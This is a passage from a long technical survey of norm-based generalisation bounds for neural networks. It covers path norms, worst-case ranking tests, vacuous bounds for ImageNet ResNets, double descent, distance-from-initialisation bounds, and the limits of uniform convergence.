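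Dividing the ℓ2-path norm by the margin did not help. Averaged over five repetitions of the experiment, the norm alone had τ = 0.372 and Ψ = 0.298, while the ratio of norm to margin had the same τ and a Ψ of 0.275. The theory requires the ratio, but stopping every network at nearly the same loss probably removed most of the differences in scale that dividing by the margin corrects. When only dropout varied, the ratio ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly.

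On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the ℓ2-path norm had a much higher τ, 0.563, but almost the same Ψ, 0.294. Depth had a stronger effect on the gap there, and τ depends more than Ψ does on whether a measure predicts the effect of depth correctly.

### How a good average can hide failures

Even Ψ is an average, so it can hide settings in which a measure fails. A measure that orders every pair correctly in 95 of 100 experimental settings and every pair wrongly in the other five has an average error of only 5%, but in those five settings reversing its ordering would make every pair correct. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory of generalisation should hold across the whole range of settings it is meant to cover, so they judge each measure by its worst setting.

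Dziugaite and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size, and ran each combination ten times. Each test compares two combinations that differ in one hyperparameter, such as depth 2 and depth 3. The ten runs from each combination give 100 pairs of networks, and the sign-error is the weighted share of pairs in which the measure ranks the two networks' generalization gaps in the wrong order. Pairs whose gaps clearly differ get more weight, and the researchers discarded pairs whose gaps were too close to tell apart on 10,000 test images.

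Each of the 24 measures they tested, including the ℓ2-path norm, had a sign-error of 100% in at least one comparison. The ℓ2-path norm again did well on average. On SVHN alone, it ordered the networks correctly in every comparison of depth, but on CIFAR-10 no measure did much better than a coin flip on depth, even on average. In the earlier study, also on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2-path norm had its highest score on depth. Dziugaite and colleagues point to differences between the networks: most of those that Jiang and colleagues trained used dropout, whereas theirs did not, and the ranges of the hyperparameters differed. The high score for depth therefore seems to depend on how the networks are trained.

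The effect of width was hard to test because all the networks had far more weights than examples, and widening them further hardly changed the generalization gap. Of the 4,000 comparisons in which only width changed, 328 remained after Dziugaite and colleagues filtered out the noisy ones. In those 328, every measure had a worst-case sign-error close to 100%. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out noisy comparisons, so the low score for width in their earlier study may partly reflect noise.

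Dziugaite and colleagues also used their own data to show how averaging hides the problem. They grouped all comparisons that made the same change, such as from depth 2 to depth 3, regardless of the other settings. The largest sign-error of the ratio of ℓ2-path norm to margin then fell well below 100%, although the networks and the measure were the same.

Judging a measure by its worst case is severe, because a measure that is useful almost everywhere will probably fail completely in at least one setting if enough are tested. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore treated the result as a starting point and looked for the ranges in which a measure can be trusted. They also tried to predict the size of the gap, instead of ranking the gaps, using one linear formula for all settings. The ℓ2-path norm was among the best predictors by this standard, together with some measures based on sharpness. The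 path norm evidently contains information about the gap, but not enough to be reliable in every setting.

### Why correct ranking does not establish a cause

Suppose that making a network deeper lowers its path norm and, separately, narrows its generalization gap. The norm would then rank networks of different depths correctly without having any effect on the gap. Jiang and colleagues tried to detect such cases by calculating how much knowing which of two networks has the higher measure reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap, when up to two of their hyperparameters are already known. They expressed this reduction as a share of the uncertainty that remains once those hyperparameters are known, and took the lowest share over all choices of known hyperparameters.

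The result was 2.4% for the ℓ2-path norm, 5.4% for sharpness relative to weight size, and 0 for VC dimension. The bound based on spectral norms reached 3.6%, more than the ℓ2-path norm, even though it tended to rank networks in the wrong order, because the test counts any association, including a negative one. Dziugaite and colleagues add that the test can miss a common cause, because fixing two hyperparameters leaves five others that may affect both the measure and the gap. The test can't fix all seven, because that would leave nothing to compare.

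If a quantity affects a predictor's error, changing that quantity directly should change the error. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss this for the linear predictor with the largest margin. Its error bound contains the norm of its weight vector w, but multiplying w by ten after training changes neither its predictions nor its error. They describe the norm as an effect of the data and the training method.

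The ratio of path norm to margin passes this test, because rescaling the output doesn't change it. But it fails a similar one, because adding two hidden units that cancel each other raises the path norm without changing the margin or the error. So the ratio computed from a network's weights cannot itself determine the error. At best, it is a proxy for a property of the function the network computes, such as the smallest path norm of any network that computes the same function.

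Researchers can also change the norm during training. In the experiments of E and colleagues described earlier, a penalty reduced the ℓ1-path norm by a factor of hundreds but changed test accuracy by at most a few percentage points. The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed mostly because the penalised networks fitted the training data less well, so the very large norms of the unpenalised networks do not seem to have reduced their test accuracy much.

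Jiang and colleagues explain that such interventions are hard to interpret. A penalty may make training more difficult, so a poor result isn't necessarily evidence against the measure. If ordinary training already keeps the measure low, adding a penalty may change little even when the measure matters, and researchers can't remove this implicit bias for comparison.

There may also be more than one correct explanation. Dziugaite and colleagues consider a linear predictor that separates its training data. If there are far more training examples than weights, VC dimension is enough to explain why the predictor does well, and its margin is irrelevant. If one keeps adding features and the error stays the same, VC dimension no longer explains the result, but the margin may. Which explanation is better depends on the range of cases it has to cover.

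### Path norms of ImageNet networks

Ranking tests don't measure the size of a bound. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues checked the size directly in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (2023). They extended the ℓ1-path norm and its error bound to ReLU networks with constant terms, several outputs, pooling layers and skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it.

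The ℓ1-path norm of a deep network can be computed without listing its enormous number of paths. If the network has no pooling, one replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input whose coordinates all equal 1, and adds up the outputs. For a two-layer network with one output, this gives Σ_j |v_j| Σ_i |u_ji|, which matches the definition. Using squared weights instead and taking the square root at the end gives the ℓ2-path norm. If the network has max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, one must first replace them with units that add their inputs up. Gonon and colleagues showed that the method gives the wrong result without this step.

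One study applied a path-norm bound to ResNets, which are image networks with skip connections, trained on about 1.27 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The bound on the expected generalization gap is the product of the ℓ1-path norm, the loss function's steepest slope, and a factor that depends on the architecture and the number of training examples.

| Network | Factor in the bound | ℓ1-path norm | ℓ2-path norm |
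|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.060 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 250 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.072 | too large to compute | 110 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.082 | too large to compute | 2.0 × 10^8 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.11 | too large to compute | 2.9 × 10^9 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.13 | too large to compute | 8.9 × 10^10 |

The numbers in the names count layers, and "too large to compute" means that the value exceeded about 3.4 × 10^38, the most the usual 32-bit number format can hold. Cross-entropy has a slope of at most √2, so the bound for ResNet-18 is about 10^29, while the actual loss is between 1 and 2. The norm would have to be about 10 for the bound to be informative. Gonon and colleagues also found no choice of margin that gave a useful bound on the share of misclassified images.

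The norm is so large mainly because contributions multiply from layer to layer. Multiplying by 47 at each of 18 layers, for example, gives about 10^30. In the network, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, and any one image activates only some of the paths. The ℓ1-path norm ignores both effects, since it corresponds to an input that activates every path.

Two-layer networks have only two factors per path, so the ImageNet figures are a poor guide to them. For the unpenalised two-layer networks of E and colleagues, the constants in their theorem give a bound of roughly 1,000, which is still useless but far below 10^29.

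Networks with a much lower norm can also do well. Gonon and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 by repeatedly removing its smallest weights, resetting the others to values from early in training, and training again. Pruning lowers the norm effectively because removing a weight eliminates every path through it. The ℓ1-path norm fell by a factor of about 3 to 10 in each round and reached about 10^17 after 19 rounds, which still left the bound far too large to be useful. For the first 11 rounds, test accuracy was higher than that of the original network.

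Networks with larger path norms do not always predict worse either. From ResNet-34 on, the ℓ2-path norm rises steeply with depth, although deeper ResNets tend to predict better. Gonon and colleagues found no clear trend in the ℓ1-path norm as they varied the number of training images.

Jiang and colleagues argue that if a bound is vacuous for every network people use, its proof can't explain why those networks do well, because the guarantee never applies to them. Proving that a low value of a measure guarantees a small gap between training and test error would otherwise be good evidence that the measure matters.

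### Double descent

In the experiments on width, test error fell steadily or levelled off as networks grew. In other cases, test error falls, rises to a sharp peak near the size at which the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again as the model grows further. This pattern is called double descent. Accounts based on counting weights cannot predict the second fall.

Linear regression shows how the peak arises. Suppose the target is a linear function of 200 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficients all have the same size, their squares sum to 1, and the labels have no noise. We fit 100 examples by least squares, using only p of the features. When p is above 100, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and we take the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Always predicting 0 would give a mean squared error of 1.

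| Features used, p | Expected squared norm | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.52 |
| 95 | 12.94 | 12.99 |
| 105 | 12.38 | 12.38 |
| 150 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Near p = 100 there is essentially only one way to fit the examples. The fit has to account for the effect of the omitted features using the included ones, and this takes very large coefficients. With more features there are many exact fits, and the smallest of them has much more moderate coefficients. (In this example the error does not fall before the peak, because each feature contributes too little to make up for the difficulty of estimating its coefficient.)

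Plotting the error against the norm changes the picture. As p goes from 0 to 100, both increase together. As p continues to 200, both come back down, so the peak becomes the far end of a curve that turns back on itself. The two branches are

error = squared norm + 1 − p/100, for p below 99

error = squared norm, for p above 101

Along each branch, a larger norm goes with a larger error, and the second descent is a return to smaller norms. But the norm does not fully determine the error. The squared norm is almost the same with 50 and 150 features, yet the errors are 1.52 and 1.01.

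Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, study this relationship in much greater generality. They use random matrix theory to calculate the values around which the norm of the fitted weights concentrates, then relate the test error to the norm instead of the number of parameters. They also call the resulting shape a "φ curve". They include a penalty on the squared weights, which can give models of the same size quite different error curves and may make double descent disappear.

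These results concern linear models and random-feature models. A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values while the output weights are trained. The results use the ℓ2 norm of the output weights, not a path norm, so they do not establish whether the error of a fully trained two-layer ReLU network follows its path norm in the same way. In the MNIST experiment, the ℓ1-path norm and the ℓ2 norm rose with width while the error fell.

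## Measuring weights from their starting values

A trained network's path norm includes the contribution of its random initial weights. These weights contain no information about the data, but in a wide network they can account for almost the whole norm. Several researchers have therefore derived bounds that depend on how far the weights moved during training instead of on their final size.

### The path norm before any learning

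Kaiming initialisation, a common way to start training, draws each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/fan-in, where fan-in is the number of inputs to the unit that receives the weight. In a two-layer network with one output, the fan-in is d for hidden weights and h for output weights. Each ‖u_j‖ is then close to √2, and the average |v_j| is 2/√(πh), or about 1.13/√h. Adding up h units gives

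path norm at the start ≈ h × √2 × 1.13/√h ≈ 1.6√h

With 64 hidden units this is about 13, and with 262,144 (2^18) it is about 817, before the network has seen a single example.

The starting function is small. For an input of length 1, its score is typically about √(2/d) in size at any width, or 0.044 when d = 1,024. Positive and negative contributions cancel in the score, but the path norm adds their absolute values.

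With 13,007 training images of length 1, a margin of 1 and δ = 0.01, the standard path-norm bound on the generalisation gap is roughly 0.035 × (path norm + 1) + 0.06. The starting weights alone make this bound vacuous beyond about 260 hidden units and raise it to about 29 at 2^18 units.

By 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, and separately Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter, had noticed that trained weights tend to be closer to their starting values than to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter proved a bound that uses this distance, but only for linear networks. A bound can measure distance from any reference weights fixed before seeing the data, including the starting values.

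### Spectrally normalised margin bounds

Two bounds for ReLU networks of any depth already allowed such reference weights. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved one in 2017, and Neyshabur, Srinadh Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved the other soon afterwards. Write u_j^0 and v^0 for the starting weights, U and U^0 for the matrices with rows u_j and u_j^0, and ‖·‖_F for the Frobenius norm. For two layers and one output, the bounds on the gap are R/(γ√n) times the following quantities, up to constants and logarithms:

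Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky: ‖U‖_spec ‖v − v^0‖ + ‖v‖ Σ_j ‖u_j − u_j^0‖

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro: ‖U‖_spec ‖v − v^0‖ + √h ‖v‖ ‖U − U^0‖_F

Here ‖U‖_spec is the spectral norm. Width enters mainly through the second term of each bound. In the first bound, this term is a sum over units, which is √h times ‖U − U^0‖_F if all units move equally far. The second bound includes the factor √h explicitly. Its proof adds random noise to the weights, and noise of a given size per weight stretches inputs by an amount that grows as √h, so the noise per weight must be smaller in wider networks.

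For example, suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units, each with output weight 0.01, so that ‖v‖ = 1. Training moves the hidden weights by a total Frobenius distance of 1, either spread evenly over all units or concentrated in one:

| Quantity | Every unit moves by 0.01 | One unit moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Σ_j \|v_j\| ‖u_j − u_j^0‖ | 1 | 0.01 |
| ‖v‖ ‖U − U^0‖_F | 1 | 1 |
| ‖v‖ Σ_j ‖u_j − u_j^0‖ | 100 | 1 |
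| √h ‖v‖ ‖U − U^0‖_F | 100 | 100 |

A change in one unit's weights affects the output only through that unit's output weight. The first row multiplies each change by that output weight and is never larger than the other rows. The last two rows multiply by the length of the whole vector v, as if every change could act through all the output weights.

### Unit capacity and unit impact

In their 2018 preprint, Neyshabur and colleagues built a bound around this pairing. They first measured how the weights change with network width by training two-layer ReLU networks with 8 to 32,768 hidden units on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. They used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation (rescaling each unit's inputs during training), and stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough for zero training error, but test error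 kept falling well beyond that width.

As width increased, the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer first fell and then rose, while the distance from initialisation, ‖U − U^0‖_F, fell. The rise in the norm therefore came from the starting weights. The starting and trained weight vectors were almost perpendicular in small networks and pointed in almost the same direction in the largest. In the output layer, the norm and the distance from initialisation were close to each other and both fell, so starting values mattered little there.

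They defined two quantities for each hidden unit:

unit capacity = ‖u_j − u_j^0‖

unit impact = ‖v_j‖

where v_j is the vector of the unit's output weights, one for each class. Both shrank faster than 1/√h as width increased. Their product therefore shrank faster than 1/h, so the sum of h such products fell even though the number of units was growing.

Neyshabur and colleagues explain the small movement by considering a network of infinite width, where training only has to choose the output weights, as in a convex neural network. A very wide finite network is close to this case, so its hidden weights need to change less than those of a narrow network.

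### The unit-by-unit bound

Suppose each unit has a limit α_j on its impact and a limit β_j on its capacity, both fixed before training. Let r_j be the root mean square of u_j^0·x_i over the training inputs, which is the typical size of the unit's input at the start. For k classes, the first theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues bounds the Rademacher complexity of the ramp loss by

(2√(2k) + 2)/(γ√n) × Σ_j α_j (β_j R + r_j)

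The proof uses the idea behind the contraction lemma, taking one training example at a time and comparing two networks on it:

1. The difference between their losses is at most √2/γ times the length of the difference between their score vectors.
2. Split this difference by unit. Unit j contributes at most |u_j·x| ‖v_j − v_j′‖ + ‖v_j′‖ |u_j·x − u_j′·x|, where primes mark the second network.
3. Replace ‖v_j′‖ by its limit α_j, and |u_j·x| by its limit β_j‖x‖ + |u_j^0·x|. What remains depends on differences in the weights of one unit, and random signs turn these into linear terms.
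4. After the last example, the problem has separated into linear problems, one for each unit's hidden weights and one for its output weights. In the hidden problem, u_j is u_j^0 plus a change of length at most β_j. The part with u_j^0 is fixed, so it averages to 0 over the random signs.

Earlier proofs bounded the complexity layer by layer, using only how much each layer could stretch its input. The new bound still depends on the starting weights through r_j, because the output weights can combine the starting features in different ways. But this term is much smaller than the corresponding one in the path norm. Under Kaiming initialisation with inputs of length 1, r_j is about √(2/d), while ‖u_j^0‖ is about √2. With d = 1,024, r_j is about 32 times smaller.

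To choose the limits α_j and β_j after training, one again needs a list of possible values, which is expensive here because it has to cover all h units at once. The number of combinations grows exponentially with h, so its logarithm grows in proportion to h. The second theorem therefore has an extra term. If s_0 is the root mean square length of U^0x_i, it reads

L(f) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + Õ( √k ‖V‖_F (R ‖U − U^0‖_F + s_0)/(γ√n) + √(h/n) )

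where V is the matrix of output weights and Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The main term contains layer norms because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the products of impact and capacity is at most ‖V‖_F ‖U − U^0‖_F.

Neyshabur and colleagues suspected that the √(h/n) term was an artefact of the proof. They described it as small in their experiments, which is true only relative to the main term. With its constants included, the term is about 3√(5h/n), which for 50,000 training images exceeds 1 once h is above about 1,100.

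Another theorem nearly removes this term by replacing the Frobenius norms with norms that, for large h, are close to √h times the largest value for any single unit. This increases the norms only slightly if all units have similar capacities and impacts. But if one unit moves much further than the rest, the bound is almost as large as if they had all moved as far as that one. The constant in front of the main term is also about seven times as large.

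### A matching lower bound

The sum of products in the first theorem is the right measure of this class, at least in the worst case over inputs. For networks with one output, starting weights of 0 and h = d ≤ n, Neyshabur and colleagues proved that some set of inputs makes the Rademacher complexity at least

c R Σ_j α_j β_j / √n

for some constant c. This matches the first part of the upper bound, apart from the factor 1/γ that the ramp loss adds.

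The inputs in the construction are the d coordinate vectors, each repeated n/d times. For each draw of the random signs, add up the signs on the copies of each vector. If the sum is positive, the network should give that vector a high score. If it is negative, a score of 0 is better. Each column of U controls how the hidden units respond to one of these vectors. Setting the column to 0 gives a score of 0, and setting it to a column of a Hadamard matrix gives a high score. A Hadamard matrix has entries of equal size, with signs that make its columns perpendicular. After rescaling, the matrix does not lengthen any vector, but the ReLU keeps only the positive entries, so the negative ones cannot cancel them.

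The result still holds if the spectral norm of U is at most the largest β_j. A class limited only by the spectral norms of its layers can therefore have a complexity √h times the earlier lower bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. Linear networks have no such gap, for the same reason as in the random-sign example of Vardi and colleagues.

### Falling with width but still vacuous

Of the bounds compared, only the new one kept falling with width on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with all constants and logarithms included and the margin set to the 5th percentile. The other norm-based bounds fell at first and then rose considerably. On CIFAR-10, the new bound was also lower than the VC bound beyond 1,024 units. Neyshabur and colleagues also divided the margins by their measure, and the results for networks trained on true labels and on random labels differed in the expected direction.

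Every bound in the comparison was vacuous. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the capacities far exceed the number of training examples, and their plot for CIFAR-10 has capacity labels from 10^11 to 10^20. Since the gap bound scales as √(capacity/n), even a capacity of 10^8, far below the lowest label, would give about 45 for 50,000 images. The experiments support the ranking by width, but not a numerical guarantee.

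The preprint's abstract says that the bound "could potentially explain" why wider networks generalise better. The abstract of the 2019 conference version, *The role of over-parametrization in generalization of neural networks*, says "could partly explain" and claims a correlation with test error only for the range of widths in the experiments. This restriction matters because, without the additional theorem, the √(h/n) term must eventually dominate the bound as h grows. Under Kaiming initialisation, s_0 grows as √h, so the main term also rises at large widths unless ‖V‖_F falls at least as fast.

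Two later results removed the √(h/n) term. Roey Magen and Ohad Shamir did so in 2023 for smooth activations whose value at 0 is 0, which excludes the ReLU. In 2024, Amit Daniely and Elad Granot obtained a bound for any activation with limited slope, including the ReLU. It depends on

‖v‖ ( ‖U^0‖_spec + ‖U − U^0‖_F )

with no separate term for width. Their proof counts how many bits one needs to describe the network's outputs approximately, and its constants and logarithms are hard to track, so its numerical value is difficult to compute. Both results also use products of layer norms, which ignore how movement and output weights are matched unit by unit.

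### The path norm of the distance from initialisation

Lei and Xie, whose 2026 paper also contains the short proof of the standard path-norm bound, restored the matching. For one output, their measure is

D = Σ_j |v_j| ‖u_j − u_j^0‖

This quantity is the path norm with each hidden weight vector measured from its starting value. It is also the sum, over the hidden units, of unit capacity times unit impact, but the bound does not require a separate limit for each unit.

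For a class with limits on D, ‖v‖ and ‖U − U^0‖_F, they prove that the Rademacher complexity is at most about

‖v‖ φ/√n + (D/√n) ( 4.24R + 2.83 s √(ln(2hK)) )

Here φ² is the average over training inputs of Σ_j [u_j^0·x_i]_+², and s is the largest root mean square of the inputs' components along any single direction, so s is at most R. K is the number of distance ranges, which grows only logarithmically with the norms and the width. The formula omits a factor close to 1 in the last term.

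The standard proof starts by pulling out ‖u_j‖, which works because the ReLU output scales with u_j. The change in a unit's output, [u_j·x]_+ − [u_j^0·x]_+, does not scale with u_j − u_j^0 in this way. Lei and Xie get around the problem as follows:

1. Write the network as its current output weights applied to the starting features, plus the effect of changes to the hidden weights. The first part is a linear predictor on fixed features and gives the term ‖v‖φ/√n.
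2. For each unit that moved far enough, divide the change in its output by the distance it moved. The factors |v_j| ‖u_j − u_j^0‖ add up to at most D, so it is enough to bound the best correlation that any single unit's divided change can have with the random signs.
3. Group the possible distances into K ranges, each ending at twice the distance where it starts. Within one range, dividing by the shortest distance instead of the actual one changes the result by at most a factor of 2, and the contraction lemma then gives a bound of 2R/√n.
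4. Combine the ranges for all the units. There are 2hK classes, counting both signs, and taking the best of them adds only a term in √(ln(2hK)).
5. Dividing by a very small distance would cause trouble, so treat units that moved less than D/(√h ‖v‖) separately. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that together they add at most √5 DR/√n.

To cover every trained network, Lei and Xie need to list possible values for only three numbers, ‖U − U^0‖_F, ‖v‖ and D. Neyshabur and colleagues had to list values for 2h numbers, which produced their √(h/n) term.

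Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for the class with ‖v‖ ≤ A and ‖U − U^0‖_F ≤ M. If every input has length R and the shortest starting weight vector has length r_0 ≤ M, the complexity is at least

(M − r_0)AR/(4√2 √n) + Aφ/(2√2 √n)

For the first part, they give all the output weight to the unit with the shortest starting vector. Its hidden weights can then become any vector of length up to M − r_0, which reduces the problem to linear predictors. For the second part, they keep the hidden weights at their starting values. In this class D can be as large as AM, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to a logarithmic factor when M is well above r_0.

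The first part requires M ≥ r_0, a condition Lei and Xie call mild. Under Kaiming initialisation with d = 1,024, all the starting vectors have lengths near √2, so the first part does not cover networks whose hidden weights moved by a total of less than about 1.3. The second part still applies to them.

### Bounds below 1

Lei and Xie ran experiments on two binary classification tasks. The first was to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST, with 6,742 and 6,265 training images, enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels. The second was to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each. They scaled every input to length 1 and trained networks with 64 to 2^18 hidden units on MNIST and up to 2^17 on CIFAR-10, each with five random seeds.

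On MNIST, D was much smaller than the ordinary path norm and hardly changed with width. With every constant included, the bound on the gap stayed below 1 for both tasks at every width. The widest MNIST network had about 268 million hidden weights, more than 20,000 per training image.

Lei and Xie write that, among all existing studies, only their bound stays non-vacuous in every setting. They compare it with eight earlier bounds, including the standard path-norm bound and Magen and Shamir's bound, from which they dropped a smoothness parameter that has no finite value for the ReLU. They leave out at least one relevant line of work, that of the paper *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks* (code repository *shallow-nets*, by biggs).

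With only two classes, a bound below 1 is a weak requirement. Always answering "1" in the MNIST task gives an error of about 48%, so a bound above 0.5 does not guarantee that the network does better than guessing. The bound also covers only the gap, so bounding the error on new images requires adding the training ramp loss, here with γ = 1.

That loss may not have been small. Training stopped once the training error was below 0.1, or after 20 epochs for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. With batches of 256 images, the MNIST networks took at most about 1,000 steps, at a small initial step size of 0.001. The main puzzle about overparameterised networks concerns those that fit their training data perfectly, which these runs did not require. Longer training would probably have increased D, since larger margins keep lowering the cross-entropy loss. The experiments also don't show how D changes as the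 number of training examples grows.

### The term that still grows with width

Lei and Xie state that, under Kaiming initialisation, the part of their bound that comes from the starting features does not increase with width, and they report that their measurements agree. A direct calculation with variance 2/fan-in gives a different answer. For an input of length 1, each u_j^0·x has variance 2/d, and the ReLU keeps half of its mean square, so φ² is h/d. The output weights have length about √2. The term is therefore

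‖v‖ φ/√n ≈ √(2h/(dn))

before constants, which grows as √h. In the exact bound for two classes, the term is 2(‖v‖ + 1)φ/√n. For the MNIST task, with d = 1,024 and n = 13,007, the values at the start of training are:

| Hidden units | Path norm | Standard bound on the gap | Starting-feature term before constants | Same term with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 13 | 0.54 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 102 | 3.7 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
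| 262,144 | 817 | 29 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

At the largest width, this term alone is above the 0.5 that guessing achieves. It reaches 1 at about 570,000 units, a little more than twice the largest width in the experiments. The standard bound becomes vacuous at about 260 units, so measuring weights from their starting values extends the useful range by a factor of roughly 2,000, but the bound still depends on width.

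The statement would be correct if the hidden weights had variance 2/h instead of 2/d, with the output weights unchanged. Then φ would be about 1 at every width. But the ordinary path norm would also start at about 1.6√d, or 51, at every width. The standard bound would stay at about 1.9 as the network grew, which is still vacuous. If both layers used fan-out (the number of units that receive a unit's output) instead of fan-in, the output weights would have variance 2 and the product ‖v‖φ would again grow as √h.

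It seems possible to tighten the bound further. The starting function is fixed before training, so it adds nothing to the Rademacher complexity. Only changes to the output weights let the network use the starting features in new ways, so step 1 of the proof also works with ‖v − v^0‖ in place of ‖v‖. The improvement would depend on how far the output weights move. In the experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues, the output weights' distance from initialisation was close to their norm, but those networks trained for much longer.

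Unlike the path norm, D changes when one rescales a hidden unit. For example, if training doubles a unit's hidden weights without changing their direction, the unit contributes |v_j| ‖u_j^0‖ to D. Halving the hidden weights and doubling the output weight reduces this contribution to 0, although it increases ‖v‖. One could look for the scaling that gives the lowest bound, but D computed from the trained weights depends on the scaling that training happened to produce.

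### Staying near the start and learning features

A low D can mean that the hidden units have barely changed. Suppose a network with 2^18 units starts from Kaiming initialisation, keeps its output weights near their starting values and reaches D = 1 with every unit moving equally far. Each hidden weight vector then moves by about 0.0017, compared with a length of 1.41, and turns by at most 0.07 degrees. For a given input of length 1, at most about 3% of the units switch on or off. Together, these small changes can still shift the score by about ½.

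The neural tangent kernel describes networks that keep essentially the random features they started with. Neyshabur and colleagues found that the weight vectors in their widest networks barely changed direction, which suggests that those networks were at least approaching this regime. In the narrower networks, the directions changed almost completely.

Wei and colleagues give a case where a tangent-kernel predictor needs far more training examples than a network with the largest normalised margin. A bound based on distance from the starting weights cannot explain the network's advantage if the bound is low only because the features stay fixed.

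D can be small even if a few units move far from their starting weights, as long as the rest hardly move. But then it may have no advantage over the ordinary path norm. For example, the four-unit solution to the task of Wei and colleagues, with output weights of size 1, has path norm 4. To reach it from Kaiming initialisation, training would have to set all other output weights to 0 and move each of the four units from a random vector of length √2 to a nearly perpendicular one of length 1. Each unit would move a distance of about √3, so D would be about 6.9.

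If the hidden weights start much smaller, most of the difference disappears because D approaches the path norm. Measuring weights from their starting values therefore helps most when a network uses many random features that training barely changed. When training replaces the starting features, the path norm of the final weights can be the better measure.

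## Can any bound of this kind explain generalisation?

The norm-based bounds all have √n in the denominator, so they fall as the training set size n grows if the norm-to-margin ratio grows more slowly than √n. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured this growth and found that some bounds rise with n while test error falls. They blamed uniform convergence itself, and constructed learning tasks in which it gives nearly vacuous bounds for classifiers that make almost no errors.

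### Bounds that rise with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. To make the margins comparable, they stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

| Quantity | Growth with n |
|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) |
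| Distance from initialisation | n^0.4 or faster |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | n |
| Two spectrally normalised margin bounds | n^0.68 or faster |

Doubling the training set cut test error by about a quarter but raised both the Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky bound and the Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro bound by at least 60%. Distance from initialisation also grew in networks trained with squared loss, which has a minimum at finite weights, so the growth is not just a side effect of cross-entropy.

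The rise depends on the training settings. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell as n^(−0.23), an exponent about half the size of the test error's. With 16,384 training examples, the smallest batches had slightly lower test error than the largest, but their bounds were about a hundred times as large. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the updates, which moves the weights further without making the predictions worse.

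The bounds behaved better for shallower networks. With one hidden layer of 50,000 units, they hardly changed, falling at best as n^(−0.066), while test error fell as n^(−0.35). At these rates, halving the test error takes about 7 times as many examples, and halving the bounds takes about 36,000 times as many. This comparison included the main term of the 2018 bound by Neyshabur and colleagues, but not the path norm.

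VC dimension does better by this criterion. Its bound is far too large, but it falls as 1/√n however the network was trained, because the number of weights doesn't change with n.

### A classifier that misclassifies a mirrored training set

The construction uses a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and p noise coordinates, with p much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and the noise part is Gaussian with variance 32/p per coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. Starting from zero weights, the learner takes one gradient step, which gives w = Σ_i y_i x_i.

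The signal parts in this sum all point the same way and add up to 2nu. The noise parts add up to a random vector that contains a copy of every training input's noise. Now let S′ be the training set S with the sign of every noise part reversed and the labels unchanged. With p = 1,000n, the values of y(w·x) are:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Typical total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
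| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | 36 |
| Its copy in S′ | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | −28 |

The classifier gets about one new example in 25,000 wrong, every training example right and every example in S′ wrong. The rest of the argument shows why this defeats uniform convergence:

1. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely to occur as a training set as S is.
2. A uniform convergence guarantee may exclude some unlucky training sets, with total probability δ. On all the others, it must hold for every function in the class.
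3. Make the class as small as possible by keeping only the classifiers that training produces from the training sets that remain.
4. S is excluded with probability at most δ, and so is S′. If δ is at most 1/4, both remain with probability at least 1/2. Since the pattern in the table holds for almost every S, some S has all these properties at once.
5. The classifier trained on this S belongs to the class. Its true error is at most some tiny ε, but its error on S′ is 1, so the guarantee cannot be better than 1 − ε.

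Choosing a different norm cannot help, because any class that contains what training usually finds has the same problem. For the ordinary length of w, for example, the norm-to-margin ratio grows in proportion to √n. The length is about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the middle term of the margin bound for linear predictors is about 1.9 for every n.

For two-layer ReLU networks, Nagarajan and Kolter rely on an experiment. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates and lie on two spheres around the origin, one class at radius 1 and the other at 1.1. (The network needs constant terms, because without them f(1.1x) = 1.1f(x) and it could not tell the spheres apart.) They trained networks with 100,000 hidden units on 4,096 to 65,536 examples, and test error fell roughly as 1/√n. To build S′, they moved every training input straight in or out to the other sphere and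 switched its label. The trained networks misclassified all of S′.

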